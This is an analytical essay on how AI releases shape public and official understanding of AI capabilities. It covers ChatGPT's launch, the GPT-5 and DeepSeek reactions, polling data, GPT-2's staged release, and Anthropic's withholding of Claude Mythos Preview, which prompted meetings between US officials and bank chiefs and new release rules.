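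The evidence on who changed their minds is mixed. OpenAI's staff had used the models all along, and the public's reaction surprised them more than the product did. Altman told Lex Fridman in 2024 that progress "all feels pretty continuous" to him. This is what we would expect if withholding had let a gap build up between what the models could do and what the public knew. But AI researchers, who could have followed the published work and used the API, expected powerful AI much sooner in the 2023 survey than in the 2022 one. Many of them may never have tried the API, though, and GPT-4 came out between the two surveys.

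The launch of ChatGPT explains the strength of the reaction better than earlier withholding does. ChatGPT was not much more capable than models already in the API, yet it attracted far more attention than GPT-3 had. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Altman agreed that a lot of the world had gone "from not believing to believing". He credited the interface and the training that made the model helpful more than the underlying model.

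Releasing a chatbot to the public was not enough to cause a shock, however. In August 2022, Meta released BlenderBot 3, which was free to any adult in the United States. It amused journalists for a few days with rude remarks about Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and then most of them forgot about it. BlenderBot was much clumsier than ChatGPT, so people learned little from it about what AI could do. To shock the public, a launch seems to need both a large audience and an ability that the audience didn't know about.

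The next big launch, GPT-4, came 104 days after ChatGPT and drew at least as much attention on Twitter. Earlier withholding can also explain this reaction. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, so everyone who tried ChatGPT that December and felt up to date was already a model behind. If they had really caught up, they should have been calmer about GPT-4, and a strong reaction would have favored the launch explanation.

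The wider public had ignored OpenAI's earlier releases and underestimated GPT-4, but some enthusiasts who had followed those releases closely overestimated it. By January 2023, rumours about GPT-4 had been circulating for six months, including some that it would have 100 trillion parameters. Altman complained that people seemed to expect an actual AGI and were "begging to be disappointed".

The two explanations are compatible up to a point. The gap limited how far people's beliefs could move, and the launch determined when they moved and how many people changed their minds at once. The explanations differ over what the companies should have done between 2020 and 2022. If a lack of access caused the gap, opening the API to everyone should have narrowed it, but as far as anyone can tell it did not. A product that people enjoyed might have narrowed it, but OpenAI didn't work out how to make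 one until 2022. So part of the gap existed because the technology was immature, not because anyone decided to hold it back.

### Three other launch dates

One way to weigh the two explanations is to imagine that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT at another time. The table compares the real launch date with three alternatives, keeping the dates of GPT-4's release and the European Parliament's vote on its version of the AI Act fixed. The vote would probably have happened when it did anyway, since the law was already well under way.

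| Public chatbot arrives | Time before GPT-4 | Time before the Parliament's vote in June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | 13 months | 16 months |
| 30 November 2022 (actual) | 3½ months | 6½ months |
| 14 March 2023, with GPT-4 | None | 3 months |
| 2025 | The chatbot comes about two years later | The chatbot comes after the act is law |

By early 2022, OpenAI had InstructGPT and could have released it as a chatbot. The public would have met nearly the same ability ten months sooner, and the jump in beliefs would have been nearly as large. Withholding a chatbot for those ten months therefore explains little of the shock. To make the jump much smaller, OpenAI would have had to launch a chatbot in 2020 with the original GPT-3, which often failed to do what users wanted. People might have decided it was a toy and kept that opinion for years.

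The reaction might also have been weaker in early 2022. Russia invaded Ukraine that February, leaving politicians little attention for a chatbot. The people who later warned about AI were not ready either. *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a November 2023 dialogue between Oliver Habryka and a colleague in AI policy, describes how people working on AI governance had discouraged public talk of extinction for about five years. Habryka, who runs an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, says many stopped following that advice only after the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 discredited their movement's cautious leadership.

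Habryka guessed that they could have spoken out at least a year earlier, noting that Bill Gates, Elon Musk and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had taken an interest in the subject in 2015. He also took seriously the possibility that people would have laughed at such warnings before ChatGPT and GPT-4. His colleague doubted that anyone could have talked loudly about extinction before ChatGPT without the backlash they feared, and had heard of a congressional office that took someone less seriously for raising the subject. These doubts seem justified, since governments had not acted on the warnings of 2015.

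A launch in early 2022 would therefore have made the warnings more credible when few people were willing to voice them. The public debate might have stayed on homework and jobs for longer. But legislators would still have gained time, which would have been the main benefit of an earlier launch. The EU's member states, for example, could have adopted their joint position on general-purpose AI after ten months' experience of a popular chatbot instead of six days'.

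A participant in the November 2023 discussion thought that holding ChatGPT back until GPT-4 would have delayed the acceleration at Google DeepMind by a few months without harming the public's awakening.

Another participant objected that ChatGPT had caused the awakening, so the awakening would have come later too. The first agreed but thought, without being sure, that the extra shock of going straight to GPT-4 would have made up for the delay. The reply was that OpenAI would still have had to tightly limit GPT-4's use, so most people would have learnt about AI from the weaker model anyway.

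That reply is convincing. When OpenAI launched GPT-4, it gave access to paying ChatGPT subscribers and capped the number of messages they could send. If it had launched both models in March 2023, most people's first experience of a chatbot would have been the same, but three and a half months later. Journalists and political staff would have been more likely to pay for GPT-4, and going directly from Siri to GPT-4 might have alarmed them more.

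They would also have had less time to respond. If public worry takes several months to build, as Pew's polls suggest it may, a launch in March might have come too late to affect the Parliament's vote in June. But Google would have begun its rush later. That delay might have been worth losing a few months of public attention, depending on how long it lasted, but nobody in the discussion had evidence on that.

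All of these participants wanted the public to wake up and disagreed only about how to achieve that. None defended OpenAI's stated aim of sparing the public a shock. Releasing both models at once would have served the participants' aim but undermined OpenAI's.

OpenAI alone could not have kept chatbots from the public until 2025. Anthropic had trained the first version of its chatbot Claude by the summer of 2022 and decided not to release it yet, but Character.AI, founded by two of LaMDA's creators, opened its chatbots to the public that September. Altman expected more competition. On 1 October 2022, he emailed OpenAI's board to propose releasing a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, "before Stability or someone else does". Stability AI was the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Altman thought this would discourage others from publishing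 similar models and make it harder for new competitors to raise money. Willison quotes the email, which became public through Musk's lawsuit.

Some other company would probably have launched a popular chatbot by the end of 2024. This isn't certain, because OpenAI nearly missed the opportunity and BlenderBot had flopped. But keeping all such chatbots from the public until 2025 would have required a law or an agreement among half a dozen rivals.

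If they had agreed, the first product the public saw might have been able to do much more than talk. In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, which uses a web browser on the user's behalf and can, for example, book a table at a restaurant. People whose idea of AI came from Siri would have encountered software like that without having seen chatbots first. Schools and employers would have faced several years of changes at once, and governments would probably have had no AI safety institutes to advise them. Altman said he wanted to avoid this kind of shock.

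The technology might not have come so far by then, though. Kahn reported that OpenAI expected to lose about $545 million in 2022 and was counting on ChatGPT to attract customers who would raise its revenue to more than $1 billion in 2024. Without a popular product, it would have had less money to train models. Google could have paid for research out of its search profits but would have had less reason to hurry. A ban on public chatbots might therefore have delayed the shock and also made it smaller. The most important unknown is how much a ban would have slowed research. Waiting until 2025 would have been by far the worst of the three alternatives if research had continued at the same speed in private, but the extra years could have been worth having if it had slowed a great deal.

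### Gradual or lumpy release

By March 2024 Altman had begun to doubt whether OpenAI's releases were gradual enough. Fridman told him that, from the outside, progress looked like a series of leaps. Altman replied that the company's goal was "not to have shock updates to the world" and that "we're somehow missing the mark". He said that perhaps OpenAI should release GPT-5 in a different way, and perhaps it should release models "even more iteratively", though he didn't know what that would mean in practice. Fridman suggested version numbers like 4.71 and 4.72, but added that people like milestones.

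Altman deserves credit for volunteering the admission in an otherwise friendly interview, since it counts against his own policy. But smaller technical steps would not have prevented the shock of 2022, because the technical step was already small. The large increase was in how many people talked to a good language model, from a small group of developers and their customers to 100 million people in two months.

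OpenAI could have slowed the growth of ChatGPT's audience. It had done so with DALL-E 2 earlier in 2022, when it admitted people from a waiting list over several months before opening the product to everyone in September. Many people on the list turned to Midjourney and Stable Diffusion while they waited. The spread of image generators angered illustrators but caused a much smaller political reaction than ChatGPT did. That may be because image generators spread more gradually, or because more people write for a living than draw.

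Small steps can also go unnoticed. OpenAI introduced its reasoning models in September 2024 and improved them several times over the following year. Yet according to figures from Altman that Willison quotes, less than 1% of free users were using a reasoning model on a given day before GPT-5 launched in August 2025. The share rose to 7% once GPT-5 began to choose the model for them, which meant that many users experienced OpenAI's gradual improvements all at once.

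A company can't promise both a gentle transition and a wake-up call from the same launch, a tradeoff that the phrase "iterative deployment" hides. Admitting users slowly spreads the news without much alarm but creates less common knowledge. A launch that everyone notices gives politicians a reason to act, but it is also the kind of shock that OpenAI says it wants to prevent.

### How much can one case decide?

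ChatGPT launched only once, and too much else happened around the same time for anyone to measure its effect with confidence. Image generators had become popular that summer, FTX collapsed the same month as the launch, and GPT-4 and the public warnings followed within half a year. The three alternative launch dates are informed guesses, and someone who weighed competition more heavily or the war in Ukraine less could reasonably reach different conclusions.

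Although it is only one case, ChatGPT's release refutes the claim that developers' access to a model is enough to keep the public informed. If it were enough, ChatGPT would have surprised hardly anyone. The case also refutes the idea that only a technical breakthrough can cause a political shock. It is weaker evidence against the claim that regular mass releases keep beliefs up to date, because before November 2022 no company had tried to release a good chatbot to the public every few months.

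China was among the first countries to regulate generative AI, even though OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT there and only some people found ways around the restriction. Chinese companies were hurrying to build their own chatbots, but regulators published draft rules before most Chinese citizens could use anything similar. Officials can evidently take a technology seriously before it is widely used in their own country, and seeing how the rest of the world reacts may be enough.

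On balance, the launch explains the timing and global reach of the shock, and the gap between what AI could do and what the public thought it could do explains the shock's size. Withholding contributed to that gap mainly at Google. At OpenAI, the larger causes were an awkward product and a small audience. This only modestly supports the argument for early release, since it suggests that companies can release models for years without teaching the public anything. The years after 2023 are a fairer test, because by then hundreds of millions of people had chatbots that companies updated several times a year.

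## Do people keep up with AI once models are public?

By February 2026, companies had been updating their public chatbots for more than three years. If people learn what AI can do by using it, this should have kept the perception overhang small. But Pew Research Center found that about half of American adults still weren't using chatbots. In a YouGov (2026) poll that month, 63% of Americans had used AI of some kind, but only 23% used it regularly.

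### How users end up with old beliefs

People often test a chatbot with questions about something they know well. It answers the first few correctly, then gets a detail wrong, and they decide it is a toy. If they stop using it, they won't notice when a later model gets the same question right.

Suppose a chatbot makes a noticeable mistake in one conversation out of ten, and people give up at the first mistake. After ten conversations, 65% will have given up (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If the company then halves the error rate, only the remaining 35% can learn of the improvement from experience. Most people are more patient, but those who happen to see the most mistakes early on will still tend to leave first and keep the opinion they left with.

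People who use AI in their jobs, by contrast, have a reason to keep trying, so they tend to learn which tasks suit it and how to word a request. As their results improve, they use it more. They also forgive more mistakes because they get better at spotting them. Two people with the same product can therefore form increasingly different beliefs about what it can do.

If beliefs split like this, averages are misleading. Suppose an AI system can do 80% of a set of tasks. One person in ten uses it skilfully and knows this, while the other nine think it can do 30%. The average estimate is 35%, which nobody believes. If the skilled users doubled to two in ten, the average would rise to 40%. A pollster might conclude that the public was slowly learning, although eight people in ten had not changed their estimate.

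Regular users can also miss progress, partly because it has been fastest in mathematics and code. Another reason is that older models could already answer many everyday questions, such as how long to boil an egg, and a better model can't improve much on a correct answer. Zvi Mowshowitz made this point about casual use in *GPT-5* and quoted Altman as saying that chatbots like ChatGPT were "not going to get much better" while AI models were improving rapidly.

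Few people see AI work on long tasks. OpenAI's Codex is an agent, a system that carries out jobs with many steps, such as writing and testing a program, with little supervision. OpenAI executives counted roughly 8 million weekly Codex users in mid-July 2026, according to The Next Web (2026). The company had 1 billion active users in total, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Hits 1 Billion Active Users, 2 Million Businesses*, so fewer than one in a hundred used Codex. The share of people who have watched any agent work is higher, because other companies offer similar agents and OpenAI had just launched ChatGPT Work for its paying customers, but it is probably still small.

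### Few people chose reasoning models

Fewer than 1% of free ChatGPT users used a reasoning model on a given day before GPT-5 began choosing one for them, according to figures from Sam Altman quoted in Willison (2025). Only 7% of Plus subscribers, who pay $20 a month, did so before GPT-5's launch, and 24% did afterward.

None of these figures measures how many people had ever tried a reasoning model. Fast Company (2025) reported that just 1% of free users had queried one before GPT-5, which makes a daily figure sound like a total. Altman did not give a monthly figure. It could be anywhere from under 1%, if the same people used a reasoning model every day, to nearly 30%, if different people did each day, and is presumably somewhere in between.

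The increase also does not show that people learnt anything. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* criticised ChatGPT for not making clear which model was answering. A free user whose question went to a reasoning model may have received a better answer without knowing why.

### GPT-5 and the talk of a slowdown

OpenAI released GPT-5 to all its users at once. *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) called it "a significant leap in intelligence over all our previous models". The accuracy of that claim depends on which previous model GPT-5 is compared with.

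METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures how long a programming task can be, in terms of the time a human would need, before a model fails half the time. Obsolete collected its estimates at the time:

| Model | Length of task it completed half the time |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 9 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 (2022) | 36 seconds |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 hours 17 minutes |

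GPT-5 could handle tasks about 27 times as long as GPT-4 could, and GPT-4 about 33 times as long as GPT-3. On this measure the two jumps were similar.

GPT-5 was a much less impressive advance over other 2025 models than over GPT-4. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #61* judged it the best model in most respects, but not a step change even over OpenAI's own recent models. Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* quoted a former member of the GPT-5 team, who said that GPT-3 and GPT-4 had each used about 100 times as much computing power in initial training as the model before, but that GPT-5 had not made the same jump. Most of the improvement since GPT-4 had already appeared in models such as o1 and o3.

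The launch also went badly. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o and other older models without warning, the software that chose a model for each question malfunctioned, and subscribers hit tight usage limits. Complaints filled ChatGPT's Reddit forum almost immediately, some from people whose work routines had broken, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* called the user backlash the largest in OpenAI's history. Altman told reporters at that dinner that API revenue had roughly doubled in 48 hours, which suggests developers were happier.

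Many journalists drew conclusions about the whole field. The *New Yorker* asked, "What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?", and the *Financial Times* asked whether AI was hitting a wall. *Obsolete* concluded that iterative deployment might be flawed as a safety strategy, because the public and the press now dismissed each small improvement.

People who had followed every release had good reason to find GPT-5 a small step. Most free users had missed a year of progress, but GPT-5 apparently didn't reveal it to them the way ChatGPT had revealed earlier progress. Most of their questions probably needed no reasoning, and the loss of a familiar chatbot was easier to notice than a gain in mathematics. So an unfamiliar ability seems to shock a large audience only when people can see it in the things they normally do.

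Someone can know exactly what GPT-5 can do and still underestimate its successors, because predicting a slowdown means judging the speed of progress rather than current abilities. People who predicted a slowdown did underestimate later models. In May 2026, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more on a revised version of the same measure.

### How Washington read GPT-5

Two days after the launch, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote in a post that "Doomer narratives were wrong". He described the situation as "Goldilocks", according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). He wrote that five American companies were competing closely and that models still needed heavy prompting and someone to check their work. He also called predictions of mass job losses "as overhyped as AGI itself".

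David Sacks argued against a rapid take-off, in which one AI improves itself and leaves every rival behind. He did not claim that progress had stopped, and Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces a passage in which he acknowledged "strong improvement". GPT-5's modest lead was some evidence for his view. But this doesn't mean AGI is overhyped, because closely matched companies can all be improving quickly.

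Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* said earlier releases had helped policymakers grasp the pace of progress, and warned that GPT-5 may have undone much of that work by giving people like Sacks "a false sense of security". Obsolete noted that Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H20 chips to China soon after the launch, though Nvidia had announced in July, before it, that the government would permit these sales. Zvi thought GPT-5 had only given officials a new talking point for a policy they had already chosen, which fits the dates better.

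Some anecdotal evidence suggests that GPT-5's launch changed the mood in Washington. Dave Kasten, an AI safety advocate quoted by Zvi, said many people there who barely used AI had asked him what would happen now that GPT-5 was a failure. He also described people who aren't allowed to use one company's model at work and so know only the one they use at home. If this is typical, many officials learnt about GPT-5 from the news, as they would have with an unreleased model.

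### The opposite reaction to DeepSeek R1

In January 2025 a weaker model had produced the opposite reaction. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, in a free app that showed the model's reasoning as it worked. Few free ChatGPT users had tried a reasoning model by then, so R1 was probably the first that many people saw. Investors sold about a trillion dollars' worth of technology shares.

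Zvi compared the two launches and argued that people had misjudged both, in opposite directions:

| | DeepSeek R1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality at launch | Good, but well behind the best models | Among the best, and probably the best of its kind |
| First impression | A clean app with its reasoning on display | Missing models, usage limits and a malfunctioning router |
| Story about cost | It cost only $6 million to train | It had cost far more than it really had |
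| Popular conclusion | China has caught up | Progress is slowing |

If people could judge ability well from a public product, the stronger model would have impressed them more. Cost, presentation and prior expectations seem to have mattered at least as much as ability. R1's users did learn correctly that reasoning models were better at hard problems than the free chatbots they knew. But many people misjudged who was ahead and how little money it had taken to get there.

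### Reactions on Reddit

Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, studied 668,063 posts from 20 Reddit forums between October 2022 and December 2025. They used language models to identify which AI model each post mentioned, its tone (positive, negative or neutral) and its topics. They then compared posts from before and after each release. The table shows the changes for four releases, in percentage points.

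| Release | Positive posts | Negative posts | Topics that grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | −8.1 | +16.0 | Errors and downtime, censorship, comparisons with other models |
| GPT-5 | −3.5 | +10.3 | The removal of GPT-4o, apparent decline in performance |
| Grok 3 | +4.2 | +8.0 | Unmet expectations, Grok's personality, Elon Musk |
| Claude 4 | +5.3 | −10.5 | Coding and automation |

The tone of people's posts is a poor guide to what they think a model can do. R1 had the worst result in the study even though many users admired it. The number of posts that mentioned only R1 or another DeepSeek model rose from 119 to 2,253, and many came from people who thought highly of R1's abilities but were angry that they couldn't get the app to work.

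The largest change in any topic followed the launch of GPT-4o in May 2024, when complaints about unmet expectations rose by 19.4 points. OpenAI had demonstrated abilities such as natural spoken conversation, and users wanted to know why they couldn't use them yet. They had evidently learnt about these abilities from the demonstrations, which weakens the claim that people judge AI only by what they can use.

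The release of Claude 4 came closer to what advocates of release hope for. Anthropic made its programming agent, Claude Code, generally available at the same time, and discussion on Reddit shifted from productivity in general to coding and automation. Rahimzadeh and colleagues read 100 posts on topics that faded after the release and 100 on topics that grew, and found 13 mentions of Claude Code in the first group and 64 in the second. These users had a product that demonstrated the new ability and work to use it for. But people who discuss AI on Reddit are more technical than the general public, and most people have no codebase to try Claude Code on.

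### When AI imitated politicians

*Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures* (Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues, 2024) describes a British experiment that tested what happens when people see an unexpected AI ability for themselves. The researchers took questions from thirty episodes of the BBC debate programme *Question Time* and had ChatGPT answer in the manner of the guest who had replied on air. A cross-section of 948 people then rated real and imitated answers without knowing that AI had written any of them. They rated the imitations as more relevant, coherent and authentic than the real answers.

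Most participants had said they were familiar with AI, yet most also believed it could not contribute anything valuable to public debate. Herbold and colleagues then told participants which answers came from AI and asked whether this affected their views. Over 90% did not change their opinions. Those who did tended to admit they knew less about AI than they had thought, to view its use in debates more favorably, and to see more need to regulate it.

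This is evidence against Ord's assumption that people who try a model will change their minds about policy. It is weaker evidence that they learnt nothing, because the questions were mostly about how society should use and regulate AI, and someone could have been astonished by the model and still answered them the same way. Of the 248 people who left comments, 66 wrote that the AI's answers were better than the humans', and 17 expressed fear, shock or worry. A few objected, reasonably, that the humans had been speaking live on television with no time to prepare.

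### What the public knows

Americans have heard more about AI since 2024, but it is less clear that they feel better informed. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found a small rise in the share who call themselves knowledgeable, while Quinnipiac University (2026) found no rise over the past year.

| Pollster | Answer | Earlier | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Heard a lot about AI | 40% (2024) | 48% |
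| Pew Research Center | Heard a lot about chatbots | 28% (2024) | 44% |
| Gallup | Somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI | 64% (2024) | 70% |
| Quinnipiac University | Know a great deal or a good amount about AI | 47% (2025) | 45% |

People may be wrong about how much they know, as some of Herbold's participants discovered. This also weakens the international survey in Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index report* (2026), in which respondents say whether they agree that they have a good understanding of AI. The report also refers to a widening gap between what AI can do and how prepared society is to manage it, but society could be unprepared even if people know what AI can do.

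Pollsters rarely test what people know about AI. In April 2026, YouGov (2026) asked Americans what "LLM" stands for, and 34% correctly chose "large language model". People who used AI every day did only slightly better, at 41%, though someone can use AI well without knowing the term.

Gallup comes closest to tracking how capable people think AI is. In 2023 and 2026 it asked whether AI performs various tasks better than people, worse, or about as well. In 2026 Americans still thought AI did worse on every task included in both surveys. The share who said so fell seven points for driving a car, six for financial advice and five for medical advice, and barely changed for hiring recommendations. The share who thought AI was better than people at helping students with homework rose from 26% to 29%.

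These changes are small, given that METR's measure went from minutes to hours over the same period. METR tests programming, not medical advice, so the two measures aren't directly comparable, and some respondents may simply trust a human doctor more. Still, the perception overhang has probably grown for at least some of these tasks. Most people who changed their minds moved from "worse" to "about as well", which looks more like slow learning than polarization.

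Americans do not generally dismiss AI as hype. Eileen Yam, who directs research on science and society at Pew, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in September 2025 that 21% thought people were making AI a bigger deal than it was, 36% thought people were making it a smaller deal than it was, and 36% thought people had it about right. But people can sense that a technology is important without knowing what it can do.

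Better knowledge might not change what people want, either. In the British survey by the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing Institutes, 40% had used a large language model. 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2023, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025). Roshni Modhvadia, who worked on the survey, said in *What Do You Think About AI?* (Communications of the ACM) that AI researchers tend to blame public distrust on ignorance. She found that people's views are nuanced and don't depend on technical knowledge. Someone who objects to AI in welfare decisions because nobody can appeal to a machine won't drop that objection when the machine improves.

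### Experts fall behind too

AI experts overestimate how much contact the public has with AI. Yam reported that nearly 80% of experts thought Americans interacted with it at least several times a day, while 27% of adults said they did. Some adults will have used AI without realising it, but that teaches them little about what it can do. A company whose staff share the experts' impression will expect a release to teach people more than it does.

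Experts also seem to underestimate AI. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute wrote that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert it surveyed was substantially underestimating progress. Experts can try any public model and read test results as they appear, so lack of access can't explain much of the error. They were forecasting, though, so they may have understood current systems well but expected progress to slow. Still, if specialists fall behind, people who occasionally use a free app are unlikely to keep up.

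### Would the gap be larger without release?

Defenders of release can accept all of this and reply that people would know even less without release. Suppose the best systems improve by 12 points a year, and that public beliefs rise by 3 points a year if companies release their models and by 1 point if they don't. After three years the gap will have grown by 27 points with release and by 33 without. Release would then slow the growth of the perception overhang but not stop it. In the inequality M < p × s × L, *s*, the share of the damage that early release prevents, would be small, so a release would have to be nearly harmless to be worthwhile on these grounds.

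Releasing models plausibly helps the public keep up with AI. When Pew Research Center asked Americans what technology they first thought of when they thought of AI, 29% mentioned chatbots and 8% mentioned robots or science fiction. Pew had not asked this before, but very few people could have named a chatbot like ChatGPT in 2021. People who never use AI can also learn from colleagues who do, or from journalists who can test a public model instead of relying on the company's word.

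A randomised trial would test the reply better than a comparison of users with non-users, whose beliefs may have differed from the start. One group would get a paid subscription for three months, with tasks chosen to show what it can do, a second would get the free version, and a third would get only a short summary of test results. Everyone would predict a named model's results on the same set of tasks before and after the three months. If people's average errors had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, about 400 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two groups.

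If the subscribers became much more accurate than those who read the summary, that would support the claim that people need to use AI to understand it. If people learned almost nothing from the free version, a free app would be a poor warning no matter how many people downloaded it.

A trial like this would miss what people learn from one another after a launch. Staggered launches could help researchers study this. Google opened Bard in Britain in March 2023 but not in the European Union until July. Before the next such launch, researchers could ask people in the early and late countries to make the same predictions, and ask again after each opening date. If beliefs changed in each place only when the product arrived, people would be learning from access, whereas a change everywhere at once would mean they were learning from the news.

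## Can a company warn the public about a model it withholds?

If people learn about AI mainly from the news, a company could warn them about a dangerous model by describing it without releasing it. OpenAI tried something like this with GPT-2 in February 2019, and Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. OpenAI's announcement drew headlines and accusations of hype but led to hardly any policy. On the day of Anthropic's announcement, the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve met the heads of some of the country's largest banks to discuss the model.

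### GPT-2's staged release

In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI warned that people could use language models like GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters, to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. It released a version about 8% of the size and withheld the full model. OpenAI called this an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right.

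OpenAI openly described the model's weaknesses. Even on familiar subjects such as Brexit, only about half of its attempts were reasonable, and it sometimes described fires burning under water. The company also thought governments should track the social effects of AI more systematically and measure how fast its capabilities were improving. That would have let officials estimate what AI could do without relying on product launches.

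The press was less careful. OpenAI's announcement didn't call GPT-2 "too dangerous to release", and The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* linked that phrase to the media coverage. OpenAI had let a few journalists use the full model before the announcement, and the digital rights group EFF complained that this had led to headlines like "Brace for the robot apocalypse". Independent researchers couldn't check such claims, and OpenAI had published a list of risks rather than a rigorous assessment of them.

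According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, OpenAI's refusal to publish GPT-2 drew even more attention than the quality of the model's writing. Many machine learning researchers thought the company was seeking publicity and damaging their field's habit of openness. People who worked on AI policy mostly approved, even those who didn't think GPT-2 was especially risky.

Some specialists learned from the samples OpenAI published. In KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), a former OpenAI intern recalls working on dialogue systems in 2016 and struggling to find a single plausible sentence in their output, so a GPT-2 story about English-speaking unicorns came as a shock. Most readers had no such experience to compare it with.

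OpenAI adopted what it called "staged release" only in May, MIT Technology Review reported, when it began to publish larger versions one at a time and study the effects of each. The company also shared the unreleased versions with selected research partners. Cornell researchers asked people how credible they found text from the three larger versions.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility out of 10 |
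|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | not reported |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The final improvement of only 0.19 points reassured OpenAI that it could safely publish the full model, but the public would learn almost nothing from so small a change. Since May, anyone had been able to try the smaller versions on a website called Talk to Transformer. ChatGPT still surprised most people three years later.

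Withholding GPT-2 didn't keep it from other developers for long. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated the model. One independent researcher planned to publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI, but changed his mind after talking to the company and others. In November, OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse, although a partner had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda.

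Little policy followed OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2. OpenAI testified in Congress in June about synthetic media, including text, but CSET's review of the year noted that researchers had not agreed on firm rules for publishing even within their own field. This doesn't show that withholding fails as a warning, because GPT-2 turned out to be nearly harmless and inaction was the right response. The damage came later, when anyone who wanted to mock a company's warning could point to GPT-2.

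OpenAI compared withholding the full model to responsible disclosure, in which security researchers keep a software flaw secret until the maker has fixed it. EFF objected that no maker could fix people's willingness to believe fake text, which was a better objection than the one about hype. Society could protect itself only by learning about the technology, and OpenAI had set no date for publishing the rest.

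### Claude Mythos Preview and the bankers

The comparison with responsible disclosure suits Mythos much better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on 7 April, reported that the model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that the software's makers don't know about, in major operating systems and web browsers. The makers could fix these flaws if they had time, so Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave the model to about 50 organisations under terms that limited its use to cybersecurity. Anthropic staged this release by audience instead of by model size, the method used for GPT-2.

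In the system card, which is more than 240 pages long, Anthropic described its tests of the model's hacking abilities, its knowledge of biological weapons and its general behaviour. For the first time, it also included striking outputs chosen by its staff, who had been using an early version since 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. Anthropic also stated that its safety policy did not require it to withhold the model, so the decision was voluntary.

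Some of the evidence was easy to understand without using the model. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell's client memo *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos to look for flaws overnight and had a complete, working method of attack by morning. Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, and developers had fixed less than 1% of them.

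Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) revealed that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Fed Chair Jerome Powell had called the bankers to the Treasury that same day. CBS News' *Fed Chair Jerome Powell, Treasury's Bessent and top bank CEOs met* confirmed the date. Many of the executives were already in Washington for an industry meeting, so the speed of the gathering makes the officials seem a little more alarmed than they were. Still, they arranged it at short notice, and those summoned included the heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs. The meeting also made the warning common knowledge among the banks.

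Officials abroad reacted almost as quickly. The Bank of Canada met the country's main banks on 10 April, and the Bank of England was preparing a similar meeting. bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic's Mythos AI model triggers crisis meetings among top global officials* (2026) reports that the chief executive of Barclays told the BBC that banks had to understand the weaknesses and "fix them quickly".

So a company can alarm officials about a model that the public has never used. That weakens the first premise of the argument for release, at least for officials and bankers. It also supports Toby Ord's view that disclosure could keep the public informed without a release.

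However, the correction was abrupt even with disclosure. A few officials had some time to prepare, because Anthropic had discussed the model with the US government, including its cybersecurity agency, before the announcement. Sullivan & Cromwell thought the bankers' meeting was "undoubtedly a reflection of those discussions". The bankers had much less warning, unless they had followed up a leak about the model in *Fortune* in late March.

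The reaction would probably have been sudden even if Anthropic had released every model as soon as it was ready. Anthropic described Mythos as a larger jump in ability than most of its earlier releases, and had withheld it for only six weeks, so years of unnoticed progress had not built up. Some shocks come from the technology itself, and a company can decide only who hears first and whether attackers get the model at the same time.

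### From a warning to government limits

Anthropic had presented the decision to hold back the model as its own, but Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, told Fox News on 10 April that the company had agreed to do so "until our officials have figured everything out". Within ten weeks the government was restricting releases directly.

*When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released* (Forrest, 2026) describes the sequence of events. Forrest, a partner at the law firm Paul, Weiss, calls the Mythos announcement a wake-up call for many in government.

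| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 June | The White House issues an executive order on reviewing the most capable models before release |
| 5 June | A presidential memorandum sets out policy on AI and national security |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to general customers and Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department orders Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to both |

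The executive order came eight weeks after the announcement, whereas President Biden's had come eleven months after ChatGPT's release. The new order ended what Forrest describes as more than a year of a completely hands-off approach, but it was mild. It outlined a voluntary 30-day review in which developers of "covered frontier models" would work with the government and selected partners on security. Models would qualify by meeting benchmarks that officials had yet to write.

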